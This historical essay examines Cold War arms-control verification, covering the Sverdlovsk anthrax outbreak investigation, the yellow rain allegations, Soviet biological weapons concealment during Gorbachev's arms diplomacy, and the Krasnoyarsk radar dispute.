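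Meselson went further in public. In April 1988 two of the physicians and a colleague presented their account to more than 200 scientists and arms control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. That September, in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks and wrote that continued Soviet cooperation could remove any reasonable doubt that the outbreak was natural. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. CIA analysts had disagreed in a secret May 1988 paper subtitled "The Deception Continues". They criticized details such as the claim that more men than women had died because the head of the household got the largest portion of meat.

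Meselson was wrong, though he was neither careless nor uninformed. He had checked the Soviet story of contaminated meat against what scientists knew about anthrax, and it fitted. But Soviet officials controlled all the evidence that could have shown whether the cause was meat or an airborne release, such as the tissue samples and the names and whereabouts of the victims. Nobody could settle the question by listening to well-prepared witnesses in Moscow. Meselson knew that a visit to Sverdlovsk was necessary, and he kept asking for one until he got it.

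### Mapping the victims against the wind

Russian journalists had been questioning the official story since 1990, and in May 1992 Yeltsin said in an interview that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". He gave no details. Meselson and his team of American and Russian researchers went to Sverdlovsk to investigate in June 1992 and returned in August 1993.

Without hospital records, the team had to reconstruct the epidemic from other sources. It obtained a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government had drawn from KGB files to compensate the families. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their families. The team also read the grave markers in the anthrax section of the cemetery, and local pathologists supplied notes from 42 autopsies. After removing three doubtful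 names and adding one unidentified man, the team counted 66 deaths and 11 survivors, for a total of 77 cases.

The researchers then asked where each person had been during the day in the first week of April 1979. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 patients (by coincidence, the same number as the deaths). They placed most workers at their jobs, and pensioners, night workers and people on vacation at home. On the resulting map, 57 of the 66 fell in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more worked elsewhere but lived in the strip, which made 60. Of the other six, three had jobs that could have taken them there, such as driving a truck.

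Five patients who lived and worked in other parts of the city helped to fix the date. They were army reservists who had attended daytime classes at Compound 32, a base next to Compound 19. One man's diary confirmed that the classes began on Monday, April 2. If the reservists were infected there, it happened no earlier than that day, and the first patients fell ill on April 4. Records from the city's airport show that between those dates the wind blew along the strip only on April 2. For the rest of the month it came from that direction in fewer than 2 percent of the readings. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

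Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores escaped from Compound 19 during the day on April 2. "This is definitive proof," Meselson told the Los Angeles Times (1994), and the evidence justifies his confidence. Contaminated meat would not explain why people fell ill along the path of one day's wind, or why they included reservists who came into the area only for classes. The autopsy material, which Russian pathologists had preserved and published separately, also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. None of the patients the study identified was younger than 24. Soviet physicians had explained the lack of young patients by saying that families saved meat for the adults who did the heaviest work. The 1994 team suggested that older people might be more susceptible but called the pattern unexplained.

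Russian officers went on denying it. In a 1998 interview that Wampler and Blanton reprint, General Valentin Yevstigneyev of the Defense Ministry objected that people had fallen ill 50 kilometers away while nobody on the base had. Both claims conflict with the study. The compensation list includes five residents of Compound 19, and the cases 50 kilometers away were in sheep and a cow, not people. Yevstigneyev added that his own computer analysis favored sabotage meant to discredit the institute.

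### How much escaped, and how many people died

The 1994 team estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores had escaped. American intelligence had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times as much. The difference matters legally because the BWC permits small amounts for defensive research, so if the lower estimate was right, the release could have been an accident during permitted work.

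William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the team's estimate. Ken Alibek, the former deputy director of Biopreparat, said that Compound 19 produced anthrax on an industrial scale. People who had worked in the Soviet program later said the leak occurred because maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter in a vent of the production plant. If they are right, the work was illegal even if very little anthrax escaped. Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, made a simpler objection to the innocent explanation, asking why Moscow had spent years on an elaborate lie instead of saying that a permitted experiment had gone wrong.

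The amount is still disputed, but the American figure was probably too high. An Army report in October 1981 argued that it would have taken tens of kilograms to cause so many deaths. That figure depended on the death toll, and estimates at the time ranged from 200 to 2,000.

Those numbers do not fit what the 1994 team found. The compensation list included 41 of the 42 people whose autopsies showed anthrax and 46 of the 48 people whom hospital lists recorded as dead. If it had left out hundreds of victims, many more of the names in these other records should have been missing from it. The check is weaker for people who died inside Compound 19, where the team did no interviews, and it provides little evidence about survivors. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a more recent review, treats the true toll as unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most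 of the hospital records. A total somewhat above the Soviet count of 96 cases is quite possible, but a thousand is very unlikely.

### Yellow rain

The US government's other main charge about biological weapons held up much less well. From the late 1970s, there were reports that aircraft in Laos and Cambodia were spreading a poison that became known as "yellow rain". In a February 1982 estimate, the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had developed trichothecenes, toxins that certain molds produce, and supplied them to Laotian and Vietnamese forces. It estimated that the attacks had killed thousands of people in Laos, Cambodia and Vietnam since 1976, and also accused Soviet troops of using lethal agents in Afghanistan. The BWC covers toxins and forbids transferring them, so the alleged conduct would have been a more serious breach than a hidden laboratory.

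Meselson took up this case as well, and here he was right. With help from scientists and officials in several countries, he examined each of the government's premises and found them all flawed. The yellow material that intelligence officers had collected as samples of the weapon was, in Wade's words, "the pollen-laden excrement of jungle bees", so the yellow spots were no longer evidence of an attack.

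The government's own later reports undermined the charge too. In his March report to Congress, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Reagan (1987) acknowledged that there had been no confirmed attacks since the beginning of 1984 and that several new studies of alleged attacks had produced "no positive results". Even so, he saw "no basis" for changing the earlier finding that the Soviet Union had been involved in toxin warfare. Officials were applying what they called strict standards of evidence to new reports but not to old ones. Wade accuses the administration of lying, but the record fits just as well with officials who made an honest mistake and then would not admit it.

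### How the weak charge hurt the sound one

The yellow rain allegations rested on samples and reports of attacks in Southeast Asia, while the Sverdlovsk case rested on satellite photographs, intercepts and émigrés' accounts of a Soviet city. The U.S. government presented the two cases together, though the evidence for them had almost nothing in common. In January 1984, Reagan (1984) sent Congress his first report on Soviet violations, which covered both the offensive program and the use of toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan in a single sentence. Later reports continued to pair them.

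Critics then rejected the yellow rain and Sverdlovsk charges together. Meselson's 1988 article appeared in the journal of the Federation of American Scientists with an unsigned editorial that described the evidence for the government's charges as "largely discredited". The editorial said that officials "mechanically repeated" both stories every year and called for an objective review by the next administration. It was right about yellow rain, but for Sverdlovsk it relied on an account from Soviet officials that nobody had checked on site.

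The critics' inference was understandable, because readers who cannot see secret evidence have to go by the record of the people who vouch for it, and the same agencies vouched for both claims. Wampler and Blanton think that the failure of the yellow rain case probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about the anthrax claim. But a source's poor record is a reason to examine its next claim more closely, rather than to assume the claim is false. By repeating the yellow rain charge, which outside scientists had good grounds to reject, the administration made it easier for Moscow's defenders to dismiss the anthrax charge, which was true.

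### What Reagan told Congress and the allies

Reagan's reports gave official backing to Western officials and analysts who held that Moscow was breaking arms agreements and that Gorbachev's offers should not be trusted without proof. The reports listed many alleged violations, from missile tests to the Krasnoyarsk radar, a large installation in Siberia. The 1984 finding was that the Soviet Union maintained an offensive biological weapons program, but the public summary gave no details of where it was, how large it was or who ran it.

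The published evidence had not improved much by then. In March 1980 the intelligence committee had seen a "high probability" of an active program at Sverdlovsk. According to the Army report of October 1981, the same committee saw a high probability that the Soviets still had some anthrax for use in war, but the report calls an active program at the site only "possible". The declassified reports from the next few years mostly contain more second-hand stories, including one about an exploding chemical factory. Yet in 1984 the president presented the violation as a settled fact. Many of the documents are heavily redacted, so they may contain stronger evidence that is not public.

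The Reagan administration also used the findings in its diplomacy. In October 1985, three weeks before his first meeting with Gorbachev, Reagan (1985) wrote to Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, asking her to help get NATO to express public concern about Soviet violations. Tass dismissed that December's report to Congress as "hackneyed inventions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*. In early 1987, Reagan's secret *National Security Decision Directive 260* (1987) instructed officials briefing Congress, the public and allies to explain the violations, keep up pressure on Moscow, build support for American responses and stress the need for better verification. This use of the findings helps explain why people who distrusted the administration read them as propaganda, though it does not make them false.

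The fullest public statement on biological weapons was *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986), an illustrated booklet by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The agency said it had seen no reduction in Soviet offensive work since the BWC came into force in 1975. It judged the effort too large for any peaceful or protective purpose and said the Defense Ministry was using modern biotechnology to improve its weapons. It named Sverdlovsk as one of several military production sites and marked a suspected test site on an island in the Aral Sea. It said the 1979 accident was probably an explosion of a pressurized system that released as much as 10 kilograms of dry spores. It added that hundreds of people had reportedly died within days and that there might have been 1,000 or more cases in the following weeks.

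On December 2, 1987, six days before the signing of the INF Treaty, Reagan sent Congress another report titled *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987), the same title as his March report. He declared that the Soviet Union "has maintained an active offensive biological warfare program and capability", citing continued activity at "suspect" sites and reports that the program might be studying new kinds of agents. Moscow had also declared some of its biological facilities for the first time, under an agreement that the parties to the BWC had reached in 1986, and Reagan welcomed this step.

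That declaration listed the site at Sverdlovsk. According to Meselson, the Soviet government said that the site studied how diseases of military importance spread and that it held no pathogens. Outsiders could not check either statement. Reagan mainly concluded that verification had become "a matter of unprecedented importance", and the following week he signed the INF Treaty, which provided for inspectors.

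### How the claims compare with what is now known

| American claim before 1989 | What is now known |
|---|---|
| The Soviet Union kept an offensive program after signing the BWC | True. Russia admitted it in 1992 |
| Anthrax escaped into the air from a military site in Sverdlovsk | True. The 1994 study traced it to Compound 19 on April 2, 1979 |
| An explosion released the spores | Probably false. Former insiders blamed a missing filter |
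| As much as 10 kilograms escaped | Disputed, and probably too high. The 1994 estimate was under a gram |
| There may have been 1,000 or more cases | Very probably false. The Soviet count was 96, and the 1994 study identified 77 |
| The army took full control of the response | Mostly false. Civilian officials ran the medical response |
| The Defense Ministry and its Chemical Troops ran the program | Incomplete. It left out Biopreparat |
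| The Soviet Union supplied toxins for attacks in Southeast Asia | Unsubstantiated, and most outside scientists reject it |

The agencies were right about the most important question, although the skeptics argued it better. The agencies were less accurate on almost every detail they added. The Soviet physicians lied about the cause but were roughly right about the number of deaths and about who had run the hospital. A careful reader in 1988 who checked the small facts first could therefore easily have trusted the wrong side.

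The most serious mistake was underestimating the Soviet program, the opposite of the exaggerations about Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton conclude that the Reagan administration's charges "understated the problem". The Defense Intelligence Agency's report devoted its section on organization to the Chemical Troops, a force of some 45,000 that also handled decontamination and protective masks. The report's main text never mentions Biopreparat, which was by then more than a decade old.

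The agency's analysts correctly wrote that the Defense Ministry paid for research at civilian institutes, and that Moscow had made a biotechnology industry a priority in 1974. But they described this industry as a real civilian effort whose discoveries the military then took for its own use. It was partly that, but they did not see that the state had set up a large part of it for weapons work, so the cover that the Soviet leadership chose in the early 1970s was still working 15 years later.

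### What satellites, journals and émigrés could show

Satellite photographs were good at confirming reports from other sources. Satellites had photographed the roadblocks around Compound 19 months before émigrés' reports gave analysts a reason to look for them. The photographs could show that something had gone wrong at a guarded military site, and where, but not which microbe was involved or what the staff wanted it for. Analysts who rely on photographs also tend to find the sites that look military. A Biopreparat plant that sold medicines looked like a civilian drug factory, which may partly explain why American assessments of the program focused so heavily on the Defense Ministry.

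Soviet biologists published a great deal on infectious disease, but their papers could show only that they had the skill to make weapons, not that they were making them. The Defense Intelligence Agency's director, Leonard Perroots, conceded in his foreword to the booklet that peaceful and military research were "virtually indistinguishable". Secrecy on its own also proved little. The intelligence committee had counted Soviet silence about the outbreak as a sign of guilt, but Meselson pointed out that the Soviet Union had for years kept even ordinary health statistics from the public.

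Émigrés identified the disease and the city and passed on the rumor of an accident, which the other sources could not do. Without their reports, analysts might never have gone back to the photographs. But most émigrés were repeating what they had heard from friends of friends, and their errors (a date in May, an explosion, a thousand dead) entered the American case and stayed there for years. They also knew about an event, not the program behind it, which was split up so that few of its own scientists could have described it. Wampler and Blanton summarize 32 documents and describe only one, a memorandum from September 1992, as naming Biopreparat. Its author had drawn on years of conversations with former Soviet citizens who had worked in the program.

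## Biological weapons work during Gorbachev's arms offers, 1985 to 1989

Gorbachev had been in power for four and a half years before a senior insider told the West about the biological weapons program. During that time the secret work and Soviet arms diplomacy went on side by side:

| Year | In secret | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The program continues under a new party leader | American and Soviet academicians begin discussing biological weapons in Moscow |
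| 1986 | A new five-year plan begins. In November the leadership discusses "special problems" | BWC parties agree to exchange information. The academies hold their first meeting on biological weapons alone |
| 1987 | The stocks remain in place | Moscow makes its first declaration of facilities and signs the INF Treaty |
| 1988 | Research continues under the plan, and the stocks remain | Moscow makes a second declaration. Soviet scientists tour an American military laboratory |
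| 1989 | Destruction of the stocks apparently begins, late in the year | American scientists tour a Soviet military institute |

### The five-year plan and the "special problems"

The Soviet arms industry's five-year plan for 1986 to 1990 was the first to begin under Gorbachev. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), it included nearly 300 Biopreparat projects. Alibek moved to the organization's Moscow headquarters in 1987 and became its first deputy chief in spring 1988. Although he was an army colonel, he never wore his uniform, and one of his two internal passports identified him as a civilian employee.

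Late in the winter of 1988 he met three colonels from the General Staff, who complained that as soon as they had organized one weapons system, their superiors ordered them to refine another. They had read in the newspapers about Gorbachev's new era with the West, and they joked that perestroika, his reform program, was beyond simple military men. The meeting was about biological missile warheads, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas believe the Soviet Union never completed, so it is poor evidence of what the military could do, but it suggests that three years into Gorbachev's rule these officers saw no connection between his diplomacy and their work.

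Alibek says that Biopreparat was developing a new weapon every year, but it probably finished them more slowly. By Leitenberg's count, the Soviet military had tested 13 agents, with ways to deliver them, by 1990. According to an internal Soviet memorandum from 1990, 12 were ready by 1985. The memorandum was not candid, so the comparison is rough. Leitenberg adds that the stocks in 1990 still held only older, genetically unmodified strains. The growth in these years was mainly in research, and little of it had reached the arsenal.

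In November 1986 the Politburo took up the biological weapons program under the name "special problems". Diplomats were then negotiating a ban on chemical weapons, and Soviet leaders expected it to bring foreign inspectors into their plants. They proposed to destroy the biological stocks and the lines that filled the weapons, and to keep everything else. They set an 18-month timetable. The Defense Ministry and Biopreparat then obtained repeated extensions, and Leitenberg finds that the destruction apparently did not start until late 1989.

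Even if the Soviet Union had carried out the proposal on time, it would have kept a weapons program that could replace the stockpile. The ministry would still have had its research institutes, its tested designs, the people who knew how to use them, and its mobilization capacity, the standby plants that could produce new stocks on order. The INF Treaty dealt with the same problem by banning production as well as the missiles themselves, but no foreigner was monitoring Biopreparat's plants.

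The choice of what to destroy suggests that the leaders were preparing for inspections more than for disarmament. Stocks and filling lines were what inspectors might find and Soviet officials could not explain. Some officials may have seen the proposal as a first step and hoped to close the rest of the program later, but they had not done so by the time Pasechnik defected, and advanced research never stopped.

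In Hoffman's documents, the officials who discussed the concealment of the biological weapons work included Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the military industries for the Politburo. Historians disagree about how much Gorbachev knew before 1990.

### Declarations that nobody could check

Two months before the Politburo's discussion, the parties to the BWC had met in Geneva to review the treaty. They agreed to exchange information about laboratories built to contain the most dangerous microbes, about outbreaks of disease and about published research. Experts were to work out the details the following April.

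The Soviet delegation in Geneva had asked for more, proposing a protocol, or addition to the treaty, with legally binding measures to improve compliance. V. I. Ustinov, a Foreign Ministry official who had been there, described the offer to visiting American scientists that October and said the Americans had been the first to oppose it, according to the National Academy of Sciences' record of the meeting (1986). Alexander Rich, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did not dispute this and suggested that Washington may have feared that reopening the treaty would weaken it.

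The Soviet government had therefore asked for stronger verification of a treaty it was violating, and the American government, which had accused it of violations, had refused. Ustinov may have been sincere, since few Soviet officials knew about the program. Those who did know could have expected the Americans to refuse, or could have counted on keeping the important sites off any list. His account does not settle which of these explanations is right, but it shows that a state's public position on verification is weak evidence of whether it is complying.

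The first Soviet declaration followed in October 1987. Reagan called it "unprecedented" and told Congress that the Soviet government had never before acknowledged even the biological defense work that the BWC permits. A second came in April 1988. The next month, Nikita Smidovich of the Foreign Ministry told American scientists that the Council of Ministers had collected the information from across the government, according to the National Academy of Sciences (1988). He said the Soviet Union had gone beyond the requirements by naming the authors and publications of its military laboratories. He also complained that the American declaration had arrived late and that the previous American one had left out contract work at universities.

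Smidovich's complaints may have been fair, but they were about the completeness of a form that each government filled in for itself and no other government had the right to check. The Soviet Union could therefore reveal much new and accurate information, describe all the work as defensive, and leave outsiders no better able to judge its purpose.

### The academies start talking

The National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government, had a committee that regularly met Soviet academicians to discuss arms control. In 1986 it set up separate talks on biological weapons. Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist and the president of Rockefeller University, led the American group. He had advised the US government while it negotiated the BWC, and had worked to bring about Nixon's earlier decision to give up the weapons.

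The groups first met on October 8 and 9, 1986, at the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry in Moscow. Its director, the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, was abroad and sent his regrets. The American visitors had no way of knowing that he had urged the party leadership to build the new weapons program. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, told the meeting that the good news about biological weapons was that the problem lay "almost entirely in the future". He said the groups were preventing something rather than having to roll it back.

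Evgeniy Sverdlov, the Soviet co-chairman, thought contact between scientists would help them judge allegations about weapons work. If he were often in touch with Rich, he said, he could discount an allegation that Rich was developing biological weapons, but without knowing Rich and his work, he could not judge it. This is a sensible way to assess a colleague, but it does not work for a state that compartmentalizes its secrets, because a scientist can be honest, open and well known abroad while people in another institute do the forbidden work.

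In private notes written a few days later, Lederberg (1986) said that the Soviet scientists, apart from Ustinov, had very little background in the subject. Ustinov told him that they had received their first briefing about a week before. O. M. Lisov of the Defense Ministry did not speak during the meeting. A physician who had treated patients in Sverdlovsk in 1979 gave a long talk with slides, which left Lederberg with very little doubt that the outbreak there had been intestinal anthrax. He thought it would be very unwise for Washington to keep citing the outbreak as evidence of a violation.

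Lederberg was wrong about the outbreak, as the 1994 study later proved. His notes show how personal contact persuaded him, although he was a careful man. But he also wrote that the physicians' account did not address the main question of what the military facility at Sverdlovsk did. He suggested testing Soviet openness by asking for some form of inspection there.

Each side then let the other see a little more. In May 1988 the Soviet delegates took a short tour of the US Army's main biological defense laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland. They asked why security was so heavy, and their chairman, Vadim Ivanov, said he would try to arrange a return visit. The atmosphere was also good outside this group. Mervis, in *U.S. Academy Encouraged By New Pact With Soviets*, reports that the academy's president signed a new exchange agreement in Moscow and then said the impact of glasnost was visible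 in the discussions.

The Fort Detrick tour made the Americans think harder about what such visits could prove. In London in April 1989, the vaccine researcher Alexis Shelokov described what a useful inspection would need (National Academy of Sciences, 1989). He said the hosts should supply floor plans, staff numbers, project lists and records of laboratory infections in advance. The visitors should check these against what they saw and be free to interview employees at every level.

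### Two days in October 1989

The groups met for the fourth time on October 6, 1989, again at the Shemyakin Institute. Lynn Rusten, the committee's director, wrote in the National Academy of Sciences record (1989) that the Soviet delegates had come well prepared and wanted to write joint recommendations to the two governments. The Americans declined because their rules forbade joint documents with the Soviet group.

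Sergei Prozorovskiy, who ran a civilian institute of epidemiology, presented the boldest proposal. The US Congress and the new Soviet legislature would each create a committee to monitor its own government's compliance with the BWC and carry out inspections in the other country. Each committee would include two or three legislators, officials from the foreign, defense and health ministries, representatives of the scientific academies and 10 to 12 independent scientists. Members would serve for four or five years and hold permanent visas for the other country. The press would cover the committees' work, and the public would be encouraged to report suspected violations.

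The Americans welcomed the general idea. Lederberg remarked that the changes inside the Soviet Union made such plans for self-inspection and cooperation more credible. This was a fair comment in the autumn of 1989, since a Soviet legislature with some independence had begun to meet that year. A proposal to let the legislature supervise the military would have been absurd five years earlier.

But the legislature did not yet have the powers the proposal required. V. Abarenkov, a Soviet arms control specialist who had helped develop the idea, had admitted in London that it would have to wait until Soviet legislative committees could act as American ones do. Rusten's record does not show whether inspectors could have chosen any site. The committees might have threatened the program if so, but with access only to declared sites, their members would have spent years certifying the lawful part of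 Soviet biology.

Colonel K. Rayevskiy, from the Defense Ministry's Institute of Military Medicine, objected to the limits the Americans had suggested on how much of each agent a country could hold, because by his estimate they would allow 500 tons of one agent. He also offered a draft list of activities to ban. It covered making and testing weapons, keeping them ready in arsenals and training special units to use them, but it did not mention plants on standby. Nothing in the record shows that he left them out deliberately, but the omission was consistent with what the Politburo had proposed in 1986. Lederberg came closer to addressing standby plants when he suggested that governments should also declare more about their production facilities.

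The next day the Americans went to Rayevskiy's own institute in Leningrad, as their hosts had arranged. Its director, Major General Victor Vladimirov, told them that glasnost had made the visit possible and that the institute did no classified work. It had four laboratories, which studied the diagnosis, treatment and prevention of infectious disease. He said it manufactured nothing and worked only with small quantities. The visitors saw a containment laboratory and parts of two others, then shared a meal with their hosts. The visit was planned for two hours but lasted four, and the mood became steadily more relaxed. Vladimirov confirmed that no foreigners had been inside before.

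### What the visitors could have learned

The visitors could learn that this institute did real medical research on a modest scale, and nothing in the record suggests that Vladimirov lied about it. But by the standard Shelokov had set in April, the tour was hardly an inspection. Rusten mentions no plans or staff lists supplied in advance, and the visitors talked mostly to a general and his officers. Vladimirov's institute answered to the military medical service, while the 15th Directorate ran the weapons program, so even a thorough search of the building might have found nothing illegal.

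The visit may have misled the Americans. Rusten contrasted the institute's "comparatively primitive" laboratories with the world-class, largely Western equipment at the Shemyakin Institute. A visitor could easily have concluded that Soviet military biology was backward, when the state had put its money into Biopreparat. One of the main Biopreparat institutes was in the same city, and its director, Pasechnik, defected later that month.

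Some of the most useful evidence came from what the hosts omitted. Lederberg asked whether the institute's mission included defense against biological attack and, if not, whether other institutes did that work. Vladimirov replied that protection against natural diseases would also help against weapons. The record contains no answer about other institutes. A member of the Soviet Academy's staff later told the Americans that permission had come at the last minute, and from as high as General Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff. A tour of a medical institute with no secrets would not normally need approval at that level. The approval could have been a sign that the military still tightly controlled access, but it could also have been ordinary Soviet bureaucracy.

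Among the hosts, Moiseyev almost certainly knew of the program, because his General Staff ran it, but the civilian scientists may not have. Dmitry Lvov, who directed the Institute of Virology, had never been to the Leningrad institute and said that his colleagues had had little success working with it. Lederberg was disappointed that only Rayevskiy would accompany the Americans there, since he thought it just as important for the Soviet scientists to see it. In London those scientists had questioned Rayevskiy about the Defense Ministry's position and sometimes lost patience with him, which suggests that they did not know about the program.

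Some of the Soviet delegates may have known about the biological weapons program. Ivanov and Sverdlov had worked under Ovchinnikov. Zhdanov, Lvov's predecessor at the Institute of Virology, had helped propose the program's expansion in 1971. Several Academy institutes had also done work for it. These connections do not prove that any particular delegate knew, and the Americans could not tell which of their colleagues did. Delegates who did not know were probably better at reassuring the Americans, because they could sincerely deny that the program existed.

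Partial openness misled people without requiring many lies. The visitors saw real laboratories, met serious scientists and heard frank criticism of the old secrecy. Prozorovskiy told them that officials had suppressed and distorted Soviet disease statistics, and that the government was now publishing much more. All of this was evidence that the country was changing. The people who were opening up Soviet medicine did not control the weapons program, so it was poor evidence about weapons, though it was natural to treat it that way.

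### The case for the contacts

The participants still had good reasons to think the meetings were worthwhile. Lederberg said in London that visits to declared sites were meant to build confidence by showing lawful activities. The participants were not trying to catch violators, and nobody proposed that the talks replace intelligence work. Keeping the discussions private also limited the harm, since neither government could cite a joint statement as proof of good behavior.

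The meetings gave both sides practice in arranging visits and a common vocabulary for discussing them. In August 1990, after Pasechnik's defection, *Biological weapons*, Shevardnadze's talking points for the American secretary of state, offered visits to any biological facility Washington had named and invited American scientists to work there. Both ideas had come up repeatedly in the academy talks. The document also stated "We have no biological weapons", so Moscow was still using openness to support a denial. But offering to open named sites was far riskier for the program than giving a tour of Vladimirov's institute. Western experts made their first visits in January 1991.

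Later cooperation drew on the same kind of contact. RFE/RL's *Russia* (1997) reported that the National Academy of Sciences was recommending a five-year program to employ former Soviet weapons specialists in research on infectious diseases. Crediting the meetings of the 1980s with this proposal would go too far, since the Soviet collapse had changed so much, but by 1997 the academy had been dealing with Soviet biologists for more than a decade.

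The best evidence that the contacts were useful is the 1994 study that traced the Sverdlovsk outbreak to Compound 19. Four of its seven authors had taken part in the academy talks. Shelokov was a delegate, and Meselson and the epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir had attended the 1988 meeting as observers. The fourth was Olga Yampolskaya, a Moscow physician who had treated victims in 1979. Meselson had already met her on his own trip in August 1986, so the study cannot be credited entirely to the talks. That October she helped persuade Lederberg that the patients had fallen ill from eating contaminated meat, an explanation the study disproved by showing that they had inhaled spores from a military laboratory.

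## Other concealed Soviet arms activities of the same years

While Gorbachev was negotiating with the West, Moscow also hid or misdescribed arms work other than biological weapons. The Soviet Union built a radar where a treaty forbade it, developed new nerve agents after announcing that it had stopped making chemical weapons, and did not disclose that it had given its allies 72 missiles of a type that was soon to be banned. Outsiders could see some of this activity much more easily than the rest, and Moscow was most candid about that part.

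### A radar 760 kilometers from the border

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles, and therefore also restricted radars. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memorandum from Nitze and Timbie to Secretary of State George Shultz, quotes the rule that each country's new early-warning radars must stand "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward." Radars were the slowest part of a missile defense to build, so a large one in the wrong place would give the other side years of warning that a nationwide defense was coming. As an exception, radars that track objects in space could stand anywhere.

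In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) placed it about 760 kilometers from the nearest border, facing northeast across Soviet territory, and estimated that construction had begun two to two and a half years earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* attributed the delay in discovering it to cloud and long northern nights.

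The analysts also concluded from the photographs that the radar was for early warning. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of the known Soviet early-warning radars, while the radars that would direct the missile defenses around Moscow leaned at 25 degrees. A biological weapons plant has no comparable outward feature that reveals its purpose.

Moscow said the radar would track objects in space. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) traces the radar to a plan for early-warning radars that the Soviet government approved in September 1979. Officials hoped to get around the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-tracking station. It would have tracked satellites too, but it was the same type as two Soviet early-warning radars at legal sites.

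American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about why the Soviets wanted it. According to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986), the CIA thought it would warn of an attack, while the Pentagon stressed that it could be the start of a nationwide missile defense. In December 1987 Reagan told Congress that the radar's main purpose was to detect and track missiles, but that together with other Soviet activities it suggested that the Soviets were preparing a nationwide defense.

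In *The Glasnost tours*, Hoffman (2010) describes an internal report from June 1986 in which the CIA correctly said that the radar would close a gap in Soviet warning coverage. The Soviet Union built it in the wrong place because the site was close to transport and saved money. Podvig doubts that the gap mattered much, because the only American missiles that could have exploited it were on submarines in the Pacific and were unsuited to a disarming first strike. As with the Sverdlovsk outbreak, Washington was right that the Soviet Union had broken a treaty but exaggerated the danger.

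### Six years from discovery to admission

Some Soviet officials privately accepted the American charge. On December 24, 1986, Vitaly Katayev of the Central Committee staff wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because its antenna faced inland, according to a note published by the National Security Archive. He added that Moscow had given the Americans many explanations about space tracking, which they disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that in April 1987 a defense magazine published a commercial satellite photograph of the site that seemed to confirm the American charge.

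The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov thought that openness would serve the Soviet Union better than denial. In February 1987 he proposed inviting Americans to Sary Shagan, a test range where the Pentagon said the Soviets had lasers that could attack satellites. The Central Committee refused after its staff warned that visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was. When Velikhov took Americans there in July 1989, the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel found lasers no more powerful than those Western factories could buy. An analyst who took the secrecy at Sary Shagan as a sign of guilt would have been wrong, because it hid weakness rather than a violation.

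Velikhov got permission for a visit to the Krasnoyarsk radar. On September 5, 1987, three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two scientists spent four hours at the site. They toured several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building, took about 1,000 photographs, and brought home samples of the concrete. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987) reported that the visitors had concluded the radar did not violate the ABM Treaty "at this time". They thought the building was shoddy, at least two years from completion and unprotected against a nuclear blast, and therefore unlikely ever to direct a missile defense.

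The visitors were probably right that the radar could not have directed a missile defense, but wrong about the treaty. The radar's location and direction violated it, whatever the quality of the concrete, and satellites had already shown both. The State Department said that the visit changed nothing and that only dismantling the radar would resolve the matter. Although the hosts had let the visitors photograph freely, the visit led three members of Congress to defend a violation that Katayev had acknowledged nine months earlier.

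On October 23, 1987, Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop construction for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept nothing short of dismantling. Reagan pointed out in his December report that the remaining work was indoors, so it would be hard to tell whether it had stopped.

Soviet officials then sought concessions in return for the radar. On November 21, six senior officials, including Foreign Minister Shevardnadze and Zaikov of the Politburo, signed a memorandum that appears in the National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They proposed extending the halt if the United States took similar steps with the radar it was building at Fylingdales, in Britain. As a last resort, the Soviet Union would dismantle the Krasnoyarsk equipment if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.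 That promise would have hampered Reagan's planned space-based missile defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

The Reagan administration refused to trade. In August 1988 a meeting to review the ABM treaty ended in disagreement over the radar. The United States said it could make no new nuclear arms agreements until the radar was gone, and that it might declare a "material breach", a legal step toward leaving the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*.

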